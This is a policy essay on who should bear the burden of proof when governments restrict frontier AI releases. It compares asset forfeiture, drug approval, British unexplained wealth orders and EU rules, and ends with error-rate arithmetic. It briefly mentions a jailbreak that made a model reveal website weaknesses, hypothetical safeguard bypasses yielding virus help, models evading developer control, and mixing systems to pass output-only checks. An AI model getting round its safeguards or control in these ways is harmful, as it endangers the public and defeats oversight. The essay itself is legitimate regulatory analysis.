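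Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this history in *Leonard v. Texas* (2017). Police had stopped a car on a Texas highway known for drug traffic and found a safe containing $201,100 and a bill of sale for a house. Lisa Leonard said the cash was hers and came from selling the house, but the state courts let the government keep it. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Thomas agreed with that decision because she had not raised her constitutional argument in the lower courts, but he doubted that old laws on piracy and customs could justify modern civil forfeiture. Those laws covered far less property, and courts had defended them by pointing to owners who were overseas, whereas Leonard was available to testify.

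By then most of the sums were small. In 2014 the *Washington Post* counted nearly 62,000 cash seizures since September 2001 that police had made without a search warrant or indictment and processed through the federal sharing programme. Half were for less than $8,800, so Cristal Starling's $8,040 was fairly typical.

Critics conclude that a power justified by rare, serious cases will spread to ordinary ones if it is easy to use. That seems right, but the burden of persuasion is only one of the things that affect how easy it is. All the seizures in the *Post*'s count came after Congress had moved the main burden to the government. Forfeiture kept spreading because officers needed only probable cause to take the money, most owners never contested the loss, and the agencies kept much of the proceeds. A legislature that fears such spread should also limit which property and which risks a law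 covers.

The government has already expanded one of its powers over AI. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law mainly covers transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick extended it to the mere use of a model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models everywhere.

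### Official mistakes

Officials sometimes seize property they shouldn't. In the *Post*'s data, owners challenged about a sixth of the seizures, and the government agreed to return money in 41 percent of those cases. The share of all seizures that were mistaken may be lower, since owners with good evidence are more likely to fight, and some of the returns were compromises. But the Justice Department's inspector general examined 100 cash seizures by the DEA and found in 2017 that the agency could link only 44 of them to a criminal investigation, arrest or prosecution.

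The June order against Anthropic may have been a mistake too. It followed a report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found that the model could reveal security weaknesses in a website it was directed at. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the view of Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, that such information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. If she is right, the government took a useful tool from the people who protect computer systems. Outsiders could not easily check this because officials published no technical case for the order. Officials would have had to write one if they had needed to convince a judge first.

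The main reply to the argument from official error is that the government could lift the order, which lasted about two weeks, whereas wrongly declining to issue it might have caused permanent harm. This reply is stronger for engineered diseases than for a narrow jailbreak.

### Why proof of safety can amount to a ban

An innocent owner may have only her own word to prove that she did not know about a crime. AI developers would have a worse problem if a law literally required them to prove that a model is safe, because they would have to show that nobody will ever find a way to make it do serious harm.

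Testing can prove that a jailbreak exists, but not that none does. If testers try 1,000 attacks on a model, chosen at random from what users will try, and all of them fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attempts would succeed. A million attempts could still produce almost 3,000 successes. Real attacks are also harder to stop than a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed and share what works.

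Opponents of licensing therefore argue that a rule requiring proof of safety would amount to an undeclared ban on frontier models. The government came close to applying such a rule in June. White House officials told WIRED that Anthropic could release its models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

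Most supporters of affirmative safety answer that they want evidence that the risk is acceptably low, as drug and aircraft regulators do, rather than literal proof. The government did not hold to its own demand either. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak that caused the dispute and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for jailbreak severity.

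So the objection defeats a badly written standard, but not every rule that puts the burden on developers. It still has some force, because even a moderate standard must be one that developers can meet. If no accepted test can show that a model's risk is below 1 in 100,000, a law with that threshold would stop every release, whatever its drafters intended. Officials who fear blame for a disaster also have a reason to read a moderate standard strictly. Some people would welcome a halt, and Sanders and Casar openly propose one. But legislators who want a halt should vote for one rather than let it follow from a burden of proof.

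### Waiting for evidence of harm

Governments have usually regulated a technology after it has hurt people. Steamboats ran on American rivers for decades, and exploding boilers killed thousands of passengers, before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. Cars were common for about half a century before federal safety standards arrived in 1966. Even the drug law of 1938 came after the Massengill deaths.

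Supporters of this approach, who do not think the deaths were acceptable, argue that regulators learn from experience which dangers are real and which tests detect them. A rule written too early may guard against the wrong danger, and people lose the technology's benefits in the meantime. Anthropic made much the same argument against binding AI rules until it decided that the risks had arrived.

But a regulator can learn from boiler explosions because investigators can study the wreckage and most of society is unharmed. The first catastrophe from an AI model might be too large to learn from in this way. A government that has to prove danger may also lack the evidence until the harm occurs, even if the developer could have found that evidence earlier.

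Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict it. The agency could make a company test a chemical only if it already had evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. Companies therefore had little reason to look for problems, since a bad result would help the EPA restrict their products. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos, which was known to cause cancer. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. In the law's first 40 years, the EPA used it to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

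Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests more easily, and it must rule on the safety of each new chemical before anyone makes it for sale. The history is a serious problem for leaving the whole burden on the government. But a legislature could fix part of that problem by making companies test and disclose, while still requiring officials to prove the danger.

### What drug approval delayed

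The best-known estimate of the cost of an approval system comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law that made companies prove that new drugs work. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the years after it. Peltzman's statistical model of the earlier market predicted that the number would have stayed at about 40 without the law. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted what people saved by no longer buying useless ones. The net loss equaled several percent of Americans' total spending on prescription drugs.

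His critics made two main replies. The first was that counting new drugs gives a useless pill the same weight as a cure. FDA officials argued that the number of important medical advances had fallen much less than the total number of new drugs. The agency also reviewed roughly 3,400 products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and found that about 1,050 were not effective for their claimed uses. Many of the drugs that disappeared after 1962 may therefore have had little value.

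The other reply was that the law was not the only cause. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries that had not copied the American law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from that of other causes. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains much of the difference, but Peltzman's simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates its effect.

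Peltzman's figure is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Companies already had to show that their drugs were safe before the 1962 law, which added a requirement to show that they worked. None of the main AI proposals would make a developer prove that its model is useful. But the law also made drugs wait for the regulator's approval, and an AI model that needed approval would likewise stay unreleased for as long as the regulator took.

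That wait depends partly on how many reviewers the regulator has. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug makers fees and use the money to hire more staff. Review times fell by roughly half over the next decade, though drug makers had as much to prove as before. A well-funded AI regulator could avoid some of the delay in the same way, but even a few months would be a long time in AI.

Unclear rules can also cause delay. After the June order, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both advocate light regulation, wrote that blocking models without explanation would make companies "slow-walk" new ones and deprive the public of useful tools (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*). Their complaint was specifically about arbitrary decisions, so a published standard with a deadline would answer part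 of it.

### Fixed costs and large companies

A safety review costs about the same however many customers a company has. If a review costs $20 million, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. A critic Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* argues that pre-approval would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators. Drug regulation offers some support for this. In 1990 Thomas found that the FDA's rules had sharply reduced the research productivity of small drug companies, while large ones gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

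Most of the AI proposals address this objection by exempting small developers. The state laws put their heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and training a frontier model already costs far more than most start-ups have. The objection is stronger for developers just above the threshold, which would pay for the same tests as their largest rivals and have less experience dealing with the officials who read them. Making the government pay for the tests would remove much of this problem, even if the developer still had the burden of persuasion.

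### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which covers federal review of frontier models. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

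Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", selected organisations that get a model early. That early release may come well before the public can use the model. Developers and officials may also choose the trusted partners together.

Developers do not have to prove anything under this scheme, or even take part. Officials do their own testing, and the order gives them no new power to stop a release based on the results. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order moved away from that idea with a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

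This clause only prevents officials from using that section of the order as their legal basis for a licence, though people often describe it as a ban on licensing. It does not limit other laws, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had. Lutnick's export controls came about two weeks later under one of those powers. At the end of June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations, and OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned to.

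Dean Ball, the main writer of the administration's 2025 AI plan, concluded that developers now needed the government's explicit approval in practice. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he says they are worse off than drug companies. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, must explain its refusal in writing and is subject to appeals. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, does not want an FDA for AI, but he argues that an informal veto can be worse for a developer than a formal licence because the developer cannot find out what it has to show.

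That remained true in the autumn. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered. On September 29 the White House had added a second executive order and an accord with AI companies. The accord is only "morally binding" and relies largely on companies to police themselves, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) notes.

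The order leaves the burden of proof on the government but does little to help the government meet it. A company whose model has a serious flaw can decline the review, and the order then gives the officials who most need to see the model no right to see it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The 37-page text never names the company and leaves some of the penalties blank (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the company's June framework (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*).

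Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports, and outside evaluators would examine their models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency or official could suspend it.

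The draft is considerably narrower than the framework:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A government agency, though legislators could make it go to court first | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Risk required | A significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
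| Source of the risk | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, or automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that evades its developer's control |
| Can missing reports or poor access for evaluators justify a block? | Yes | No |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the best account of who would have to prove what. Under the draft bill, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case that the model poses the risk, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model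 in use.

Commerce would therefore have the burden of persuasion on the whole question. Hashim describes no standard of proof. If the final text did not set one, the judge would probably apply the ordinary civil standard and require Commerce to show that the risk more likely than not exists. Commerce would not have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. But suppose the judge thought a model was equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1 in 100 chance of causing an epidemic. Commerce would lose, even though the overall chance of an epidemic would be 1 in 200.

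Developers would get much more protection than property owners do. Police can take cash before the government has proved anything in court, while the draft would require Commerce to win in court before the model came off the market.

Anthropic had recent reasons to want a judge who owes the department no deference, which is a good safeguard against an official with a grudge. Its models had disappeared from the market in June after what *Politico* described as a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and executives. That same month, in a passage that the law professor Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei had said the power to block models must come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

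Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft along these lines but conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that federal workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's limits on state laws and says it is open to discussing the burden on Commerce, but it has not committed to lowering that burden.

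The draft's hardest problem is where Commerce would get its evidence. As Mowshowitz points out, the evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, and the company would choose the evaluator. Evaluators could also certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. If an evaluator missed a danger, Commerce would probably have nothing to show the judge until someone outside the company discovered it.

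## The case for dividing the burden

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, which is a good reason to make them produce it. But a duty to prove safety may be impossible to meet, and officials make mistakes. A compromise is to split the burden of proof. The developer has the burden of production and must hand over what it knows. The government keeps the burden of persuasion and must convince a judge, or some other neutral decision-maker, that the model is too dangerous.

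Some versions add a first step in which the government must show reasonable grounds for suspicion before the developer has to answer. This protects companies from pointless demands, but it also means the government needs some evidence before it can ask for more.

Anthropic's October draft bill divides the burden in roughly this way, but it could leave Commerce with nothing to take to court. British investigators had a similar problem with suspicious wealth, and in 2017 Parliament gave them a new power to deal with it.

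### How an unexplained wealth order works

British police often suspected that a foreign official had bought a London house with stolen money, but the evidence was in a country whose government would not help. A court can now issue an unexplained wealth order, which requires the owner to explain how they lawfully obtained the property.

Zamira Hajiyeva was the first person to receive one. She had a house in Knightsbridge worth about £14 million and had spent £16 million at Harrods. Her husband, the former chairman of the International Bank of Azerbaijan, was in prison there for defrauding it. To get an order over a house like hers, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) must satisfy a High Court judge that:

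- there is reasonable cause to believe that the person holds the property and that it is worth more than £50,000;
- there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the person's known lawful income was too small to buy it or, since 2022, that it came from unlawful conduct;
- the person is a senior foreign official, or a relative or close associate of one, or there are reasonable grounds to suspect that they or someone connected with them has been involved in serious crime.

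In *NCA v Baker + Ors*, the judge Lang (2020) explained that suspicion means thinking that something may be true, while belief means thinking that it is. Neither amounts to proof, but the judge must be personally satisfied that the grounds exist, and can refuse the order even then. The agency usually applies without telling the owner, and the judge can freeze the property at the same time so that nobody sells it. The owner can ask the court to cancel the order, and the judge considers the conditions afresh.

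The owner must state what interest they have in the property and how they obtained it, and may have to produce documents. If they fail to reply without a reasonable excuse, the court in any later forfeiture case presumes that the property is the proceeds of crime "unless the contrary is shown", under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 362C* (2017), so the burden of persuasion falls on the owner. If they do reply, there is no presumption, and the agency must prove on the balance of probabilities that the property came from crime. An owner who lies can go to prison, but prosecutors generally cannot use truthful answers in a criminal case.

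The order reverses the burden of proof only for owners who do not answer, although the Crown Prosecution Service says it "essentially flips the burden of proof". A British owner mainly has to explain how they got the property, while under section 1615, the American customs rule, the owner has to win the whole case once the government shows probable cause.

The duty to explain is also weaker than it looks, because section 362C protects an owner who merely "purports to comply". Even an unconvincing reply is enough to avoid the presumption. An AI law with the same wording would let a developer avoid the same presumption by filing a long but evasive safety case.

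### NCA v Baker and the 2022 reforms

In May 2019 the NCA obtained three orders over London homes worth about £80 million. It suspected that Rakhat Aliyev, a former Kazakh official who had died in an Austrian prison in 2015, had used the homes to launder money. Offshore companies had bought them and later passed them to private foundations in Panama and Curaçao.

That August, the owners' lawyers sent the agency a detailed letter. They identified the real owners as Aliyev's former wife, Dariga Nazarbayeva, who is a daughter of Kazakhstan's former president, and the couple's son, Nurali. They said Aliyev had nothing to do with the purchases. The NCA refused to withdraw the orders, and in April 2020 Lang cancelled all three.

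Lang found that the agency had neglected "some obvious lines of enquiry" and had not fairly considered the owners' letter. Its investigator knew that Nurali Aliyev lived in one of the houses, but had not properly looked into whether he had bought it himself. The agency had also relied heavily on the family's secretive way of holding the property. Lang accepted that the transfers to foundations had a tax motive, and did not think that secrecy alone showed the money was criminal. By June the NCA had finally lost the case, according to Kingsley Napley's *End of the road for the NCA in NCA v Baker* (2020).

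Another law firm, CMS, thought the reporting of the case was misleading. Its *Latest UWO judgment shows that the checks and balances built into the process work* argues that there was nothing wrong with the law, because the low threshold for getting an order makes a proper review afterwards necessary. That seems right about the owners' rights, but the judgment also shows how hard it can be to check an explanation. Nurali Aliyev had paid for his house mainly with a $65 million loan from Nurbank, a Kazakh bank that he had chaired and that his mother had controlled at the end of 2007. Lang found that the loan was legitimate, citing the bank's confirmation, its statements and its audit by Ernst & Young. The agency's main reply was that Aliyev had once been a major shareholder, but he had lost his connection with the bank before it made the loan.

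An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. A developer might send it hundreds of pages of test results, and the regulator could do little with them unless its own staff or an evaluator it trusted could rerun the tests.

After these early cases the agency stopped using the power for a while. By February 2022 it had obtained nine orders in four cases, none after 2019, according to Financial Institutions News' *Parliament publishes UWO briefing* (2022). Parliament changed the rules in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. The official notes to the *Economic Crime (Transparency And Enforcement) Act 2022* (2022) explain the main changes. Agencies can now demand answers from the officers of a company that holds property, as well as from the company. They can rely on suspicion that the property came from crime, without comparing its price with the owner's income. A freeze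 can last up to 186 days after the owner replies, rather than 60. An agency that loses no longer has to pay the owner's legal costs unless it acted dishonestly, unreasonably or improperly.

Agencies obtained five orders in the year to May 2025, and the Home Office's *Unexplained wealth orders annual report 2024 to 2025* (2026) gives the protection from costs as one reason for the increase. Larger cases followed. In November 2025 a judge froze £29.1 million in two bank accounts, as Solicitors Journal's *NCA v Chameleon Capital Holdings* reports, and in March 2026 the CPS obtained an order covering 85 London flats worth more than £81 million.

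The courts have also given agencies more freedom since *Baker*. In a 2026 case, a woman had acquired assets worth about £6 million at the ages of 19 and 21, while in Britain on a student visa. She argued that the NCA should have made more enquiries before asking her about the assets. The High Court held that an agency may rely on published news reports and need not exhaust its other options before questioning the owner. Price and Jenkins, lawyers at Burges Salmon, expect the decision to make agencies more confident.

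Even so, the results are modest. The government had predicted about 20 investigations a year, but Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) counts only eight in seven years. They helped recover £43.1 million, or 2.3 percent of the criminal assets that British agencies recovered in that time. The NCA's three successes all ended in settlements. Hajiyeva agreed in 2024 to give up her house and a golf club, but she admitted nothing and will receive 30 percent of the sale proceeds. Binghai Su, a Chinese businessman, gave up nine flats and three dinosaur skeletons on similar terms and keeps 25 percent, according to Spotlight on Corruption. No court decided where the money came from in either case.

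### Ireland and the European Court of Human Rights

Ireland has divided the burden since 1996. In June of that year, criminals murdered Veronica Guerin, a journalist who reported on drug gangs, and Jerry McCabe, a police detective. Within months, parliament passed the Proceeds of Crime Act and set up the Criminal Assets Bureau, which brings together police, tax and welfare officials.

The bureau asks the High Court to freeze property it believes is the proceeds of crime. A police chief superintendent or a senior tax official can state that belief in court. If the judge finds reasonable grounds for it, the statement counts as evidence. The officer may have based the belief on informers and can usually refuse to name them. Once the bureau has made a plausible case, the owner has to answer it. In an early case brought by John Gilligan, whom the bureau was pursuing, the High Court upheld the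 scheme but warned that judges should be slow to act on an officer's belief without other supporting evidence.

The bureau uses this power fairly often for a small country. In 2025 it obtained 25 freezing orders over 129 assets, according to the Irish Examiner's *Criminal Assets Bureau returned almost €15m to the exchequer last year*. Irish Legal News' *Cab recovered €14.9m from organised crime last year* reports that the €14.9 million recovered that year included unpaid tax and welfare money, so forfeiture accounted for only part of it.

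A similar rule for AI would let a senior official's belief that a model is dangerous count as evidence. This might help if the belief rested on secret intelligence about, for example, a terrorist group's use of the model. But the developer could hardly challenge a source it was not allowed to know about. The June order against Anthropic, for which officials published no technical case, shows why a judge should want more evidence than an official's belief.

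In *Gogitidze and Others v. Georgia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a government can shift the burden of proof. Sergo Gogitidze had been a deputy interior minister and then head of the audit office in Ajaria, a region of Georgia. A prosecutor calculated that he had earned less than €8,000 in the two posts, but that he and his family had property worth about €450,000. The Georgian courts ordered them to forfeit much of it after the family failed to show that they had bought it lawfully.

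The European court found no violation of their rights. It accepted that a government can take property when its illegal origin is probable and the owner cannot prove otherwise. But the prosecutor had first made a substantiated claim, and the family had been able to reply to it in court. In *Todorov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), the same court ruled against Bulgaria in several cases where judges had taken people's property without properly explaining how it was linked to crime. A reversed burden can therefore be lawful in Europe, but the government usually has to substantiate its claim first.

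### Whether Europe has the American problem

The typical American complaint is about an owner like Cristal Starling, who loses a few thousand dollars because she misses a deadline. Unexplained wealth orders cannot produce many cases like hers. They apply only to property worth more than £50,000, a High Court judge has to approve each one, and there have been very few.

Britain's account freezing orders are closer to American forfeiture. A magistrate can freeze any bank account containing at least £1,000 on reasonable suspicion, often on little more than a report from the bank. Police must later prove that the money is linked to crime, but the holder may have only 30 days to contest the claim and loses the money by default if they do not. There were 2,182 of these cases in the year to March 2025. British agencies also keep part of what they recover.

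It is hard to know how often innocent people lose money this way. Since 2018 agencies have permanently taken 29 percent of the money they froze in bank accounts. The other 71 percent includes money in unfinished cases, so it does not measure mistakes. The figures Spotlight reports also leave out how many account holders never replied. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* that an official reviewer had found no misuse in 2023 and 2024, but that reviewer looked only at searches carried out without a judge's prior approval.

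Secrecy makes the evidence on wealth orders poor too. Judges normally hear the applications in private. In *National Crime Agency v GKC (No 2)* (Fordham, 2026), a lawyer told the court that there may have been up to ten other cases in which the public never learned who the owner was. The court had listed the application in that case as "BOM v BMR", which would have meant nothing to a journalist. The American abuses became known largely because reporters obtained records of tens of thousands of seizures and campaigners represented the owners.

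So the lack of recorded abuse is weak evidence that the British system would treat Starling well. That evidence is more useful for AI, because a frontier developer is much more like the owners in *Baker*. Such a company can hire excellent lawyers, answer on time and overwhelm an agency with documents. The main danger in giving it a fair hearing is that the government will be badly prepared.

### Presumptions in EU law on AI

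The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Systemic risk means risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The company training the model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

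When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model is an exception whose particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The company has to substantiate this, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. For a smaller model, the burden is on the Commission, which must make a case based on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users before designating it as posing systemic risk. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law does.

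The amount of computing is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training ends, and officials do not need to find anything suspicious first. But it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. A rough guide is acceptable here because a company that fails to rebut the Act's presumption can still sell its model, though it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A presumption that kept the model off the market would need a much more accurate trigger.

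The EU's revised Product Liability Directive divides the burden more finely, although it applies only after someone has suffered harm. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Suppose an insulin pump controlled by AI gives a patient an overdose. She normally has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.

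If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also do so if she shows that the pump broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Even after full disclosure, she may find it excessively difficult to prove her case, perhaps because she would have to explain how the AI works internally. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both, if she shows that what it presumes is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

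This sequence fits AI better than the British order does, because a court can penalise a manufacturer for withholding relevant evidence even if it has sent some material. But under the directive, a company in most cases escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers might use this defence often, though national governments can limit it.

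### A divided rule for one model

A law could combine these elements for a frontier model. The rule below would apply to a single new model from a developer large enough to fall under the American state laws. A judge could block the release if the chance of a catastrophe in the model's first year on the market, with its safeguards in place, was above 1 in 1,000. "Catastrophe" would mean roughly what it means in the state laws.

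| Deadline | Who acts | What they do | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Developer | Files all its safety tests, including failures, with an explanation of its safeguards and a report from an evaluator chosen by the agency | Complete and truthful; no need to prove safety |
| Day 30 | Agency | Asks a judge to order an explanation of a specific danger, or lets the release go ahead | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the risk is above the limit |
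| Day 35 | Judge | Grants or refuses the order; a refusal allows the release | The same |
| Day 60 | Developer | Answers each question with the evidence it has | A missing or evasive answer creates a presumption that the risk is above the limit |
| Day 90 | Judge | Holds a hearing and decides; if there is no decision by then, the developer may release | The agency must show that the risk is above the limit, by a preponderance of the evidence; if the presumption applies, the developer must show that it is not |

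The developer could not release the model until it had filed everything due on day 0. The judge, rather than the agency, would decide whether an answer was evasive, which would close the gap in the British law. Prosecutors could not use honest answers in a criminal case, so staff would have less reason to hide problems. The agency would choose the evaluator, whereas the Anthropic draft leaves that choice to the developer.

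The risk the agency has to prove is the overall chance of catastrophe, averaged over the possibilities the judge considers. Suppose the evaluator got round the safeguards and obtained expert help with a dangerous virus, and the developer says it has fixed the problem. The judge thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the fix works and the danger is negligible, and a 5 percent chance that it fails and leaves a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 2,000, so the developer can release the model. If the judge thought the fix had a 20 percent chance of failing, the overall risk would be 1 in 500 and the agency would win.

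The limit on risk matters here as much as the burden does. Under the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues use as an illustration, a judge who was 99 percent sure the fix worked would still have to block the model, because the remaining doubt would put the risk at 1 in 10,000. The government would formally bear the burden of persuasion but would win almost every case involving any serious doubt.

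The filing also should not be a checklist of separate pass marks. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks the rules, without losing any that comply, only if every random mixture of failing systems also counts as a failure. Suppose a service must block 90 percent of dangerous requests about biology and 90 percent of those about hacking. One model blocks 99 percent and 85 percent, and another blocks 85 percent and 99 percent. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random blocks 92 percent of each kind and passes. Under the drafted rule, the evaluator would need enough access to test each model separately.

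The rule addresses several objections to leaving the burden on the government. Officials would see the developer's evidence before release instead of waiting for an injury. A company that hid a bad result would risk losing its case, whereas chemical companies under the old Toxic Substances Control Act had good reason not to look for bad results.

This rule does not satisfy people who think ignorance should count against the developer. If the tests are poor and nobody has a specific reason for concern, the agency has no grounds for an order and the release goes ahead on day 30. The release also goes ahead if the agency lacks the staff to read the file in time. Supporters of affirmative safety would also object to the limit, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe from each model adds up when companies release dozens. The rule also covers only release, so a developer could use a dangerous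 model internally without filing anything.

The rule's advantage for opponents of licensing is that no developer would have to prove a jailbreak impossible. Officials would have to name a danger, give their reasons to a judge and accept a deadline, which is much more than Anthropic got in June. Small developers would be exempt. But every large developer would still wait at least 30 days, even with a harmless model, and would have to give the government valuable technical secrets.

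Opponents could also reasonably doubt that the safeguards would last. After the NCA lost *Baker* because it had investigated badly, Parliament made unexplained wealth orders easier to get and reduced what the agency pays when it loses. Congress might do the same for an AI agency after its first embarrassing defeat.

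## How the placement of the burden changes the errors

Any rule on releasing AI models will sometimes lead the government to block a safe model and sometimes let a dangerous one go on sale. People who want developers to prove safety mostly fear the dangerous release, while people who want the government to prove danger mostly fear losing safe models. Simple arithmetic shows when moving the burden of proof changes the number of these mistakes.

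### How sure the government should be

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a model will cause serious harm if its developer releases it. Call the cost of blocking a safe model C<sub>block</sub> and the cost of releasing a dangerous one C<sub>release</sub>. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>block</sub>. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × C<sub>release</sub>. The official should block the model when releasing it has the higher expected cost, which happens when

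*p* > C<sub>block</sub> / (C<sub>block</sub> + C<sub>release</sub>).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a dispute over money, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the "more likely than not" standard.

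Few people on either side think that releasing a dangerous frontier model and blocking a safe one are equally bad mistakes. If the first is 99 times as bad as the second, blocking does less expected harm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. Blocking a model harms its users, such as defenders who must do without a security tool, but the harm is smaller if the developer can fix the model and release it a month later. Releasing a dangerous model does more harm if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

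### A hypothetical thousand models

Suppose developers want to release 1,000 models, 20 of which would cause serious harm. Suppose also that each model undergoes a safety test that is right 90 percent of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. Real tests may be much less accurate.

The test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models and misses 2. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 15.5 percent chance of being dangerous (18 of 116), and a model that passes has about a 0.2 percent chance.

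If the government has to show that a model is more likely than not dangerous, it will never succeed, because even a flagged model is probably safe. All 1,000 models go on sale. If the developer has the burden instead, and must show that its model is more likely than not safe, even the developer of a flagged model will succeed, because 84.5 percent of flagged models are safe. All 1,000 models still go on sale, including the 20 dangerous ones.

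Changing the standard has a much larger effect. If the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1 percent, it can do so only for models that pass the test. The regulator blocks 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and 2 dangerous models go on sale. If the government instead had to show that the chance was above 1 percent, the regulator would block the same 116 models. The burden of persuasion makes no difference here because both sides have the same test results, and no result leaves the evidence evenly balanced.

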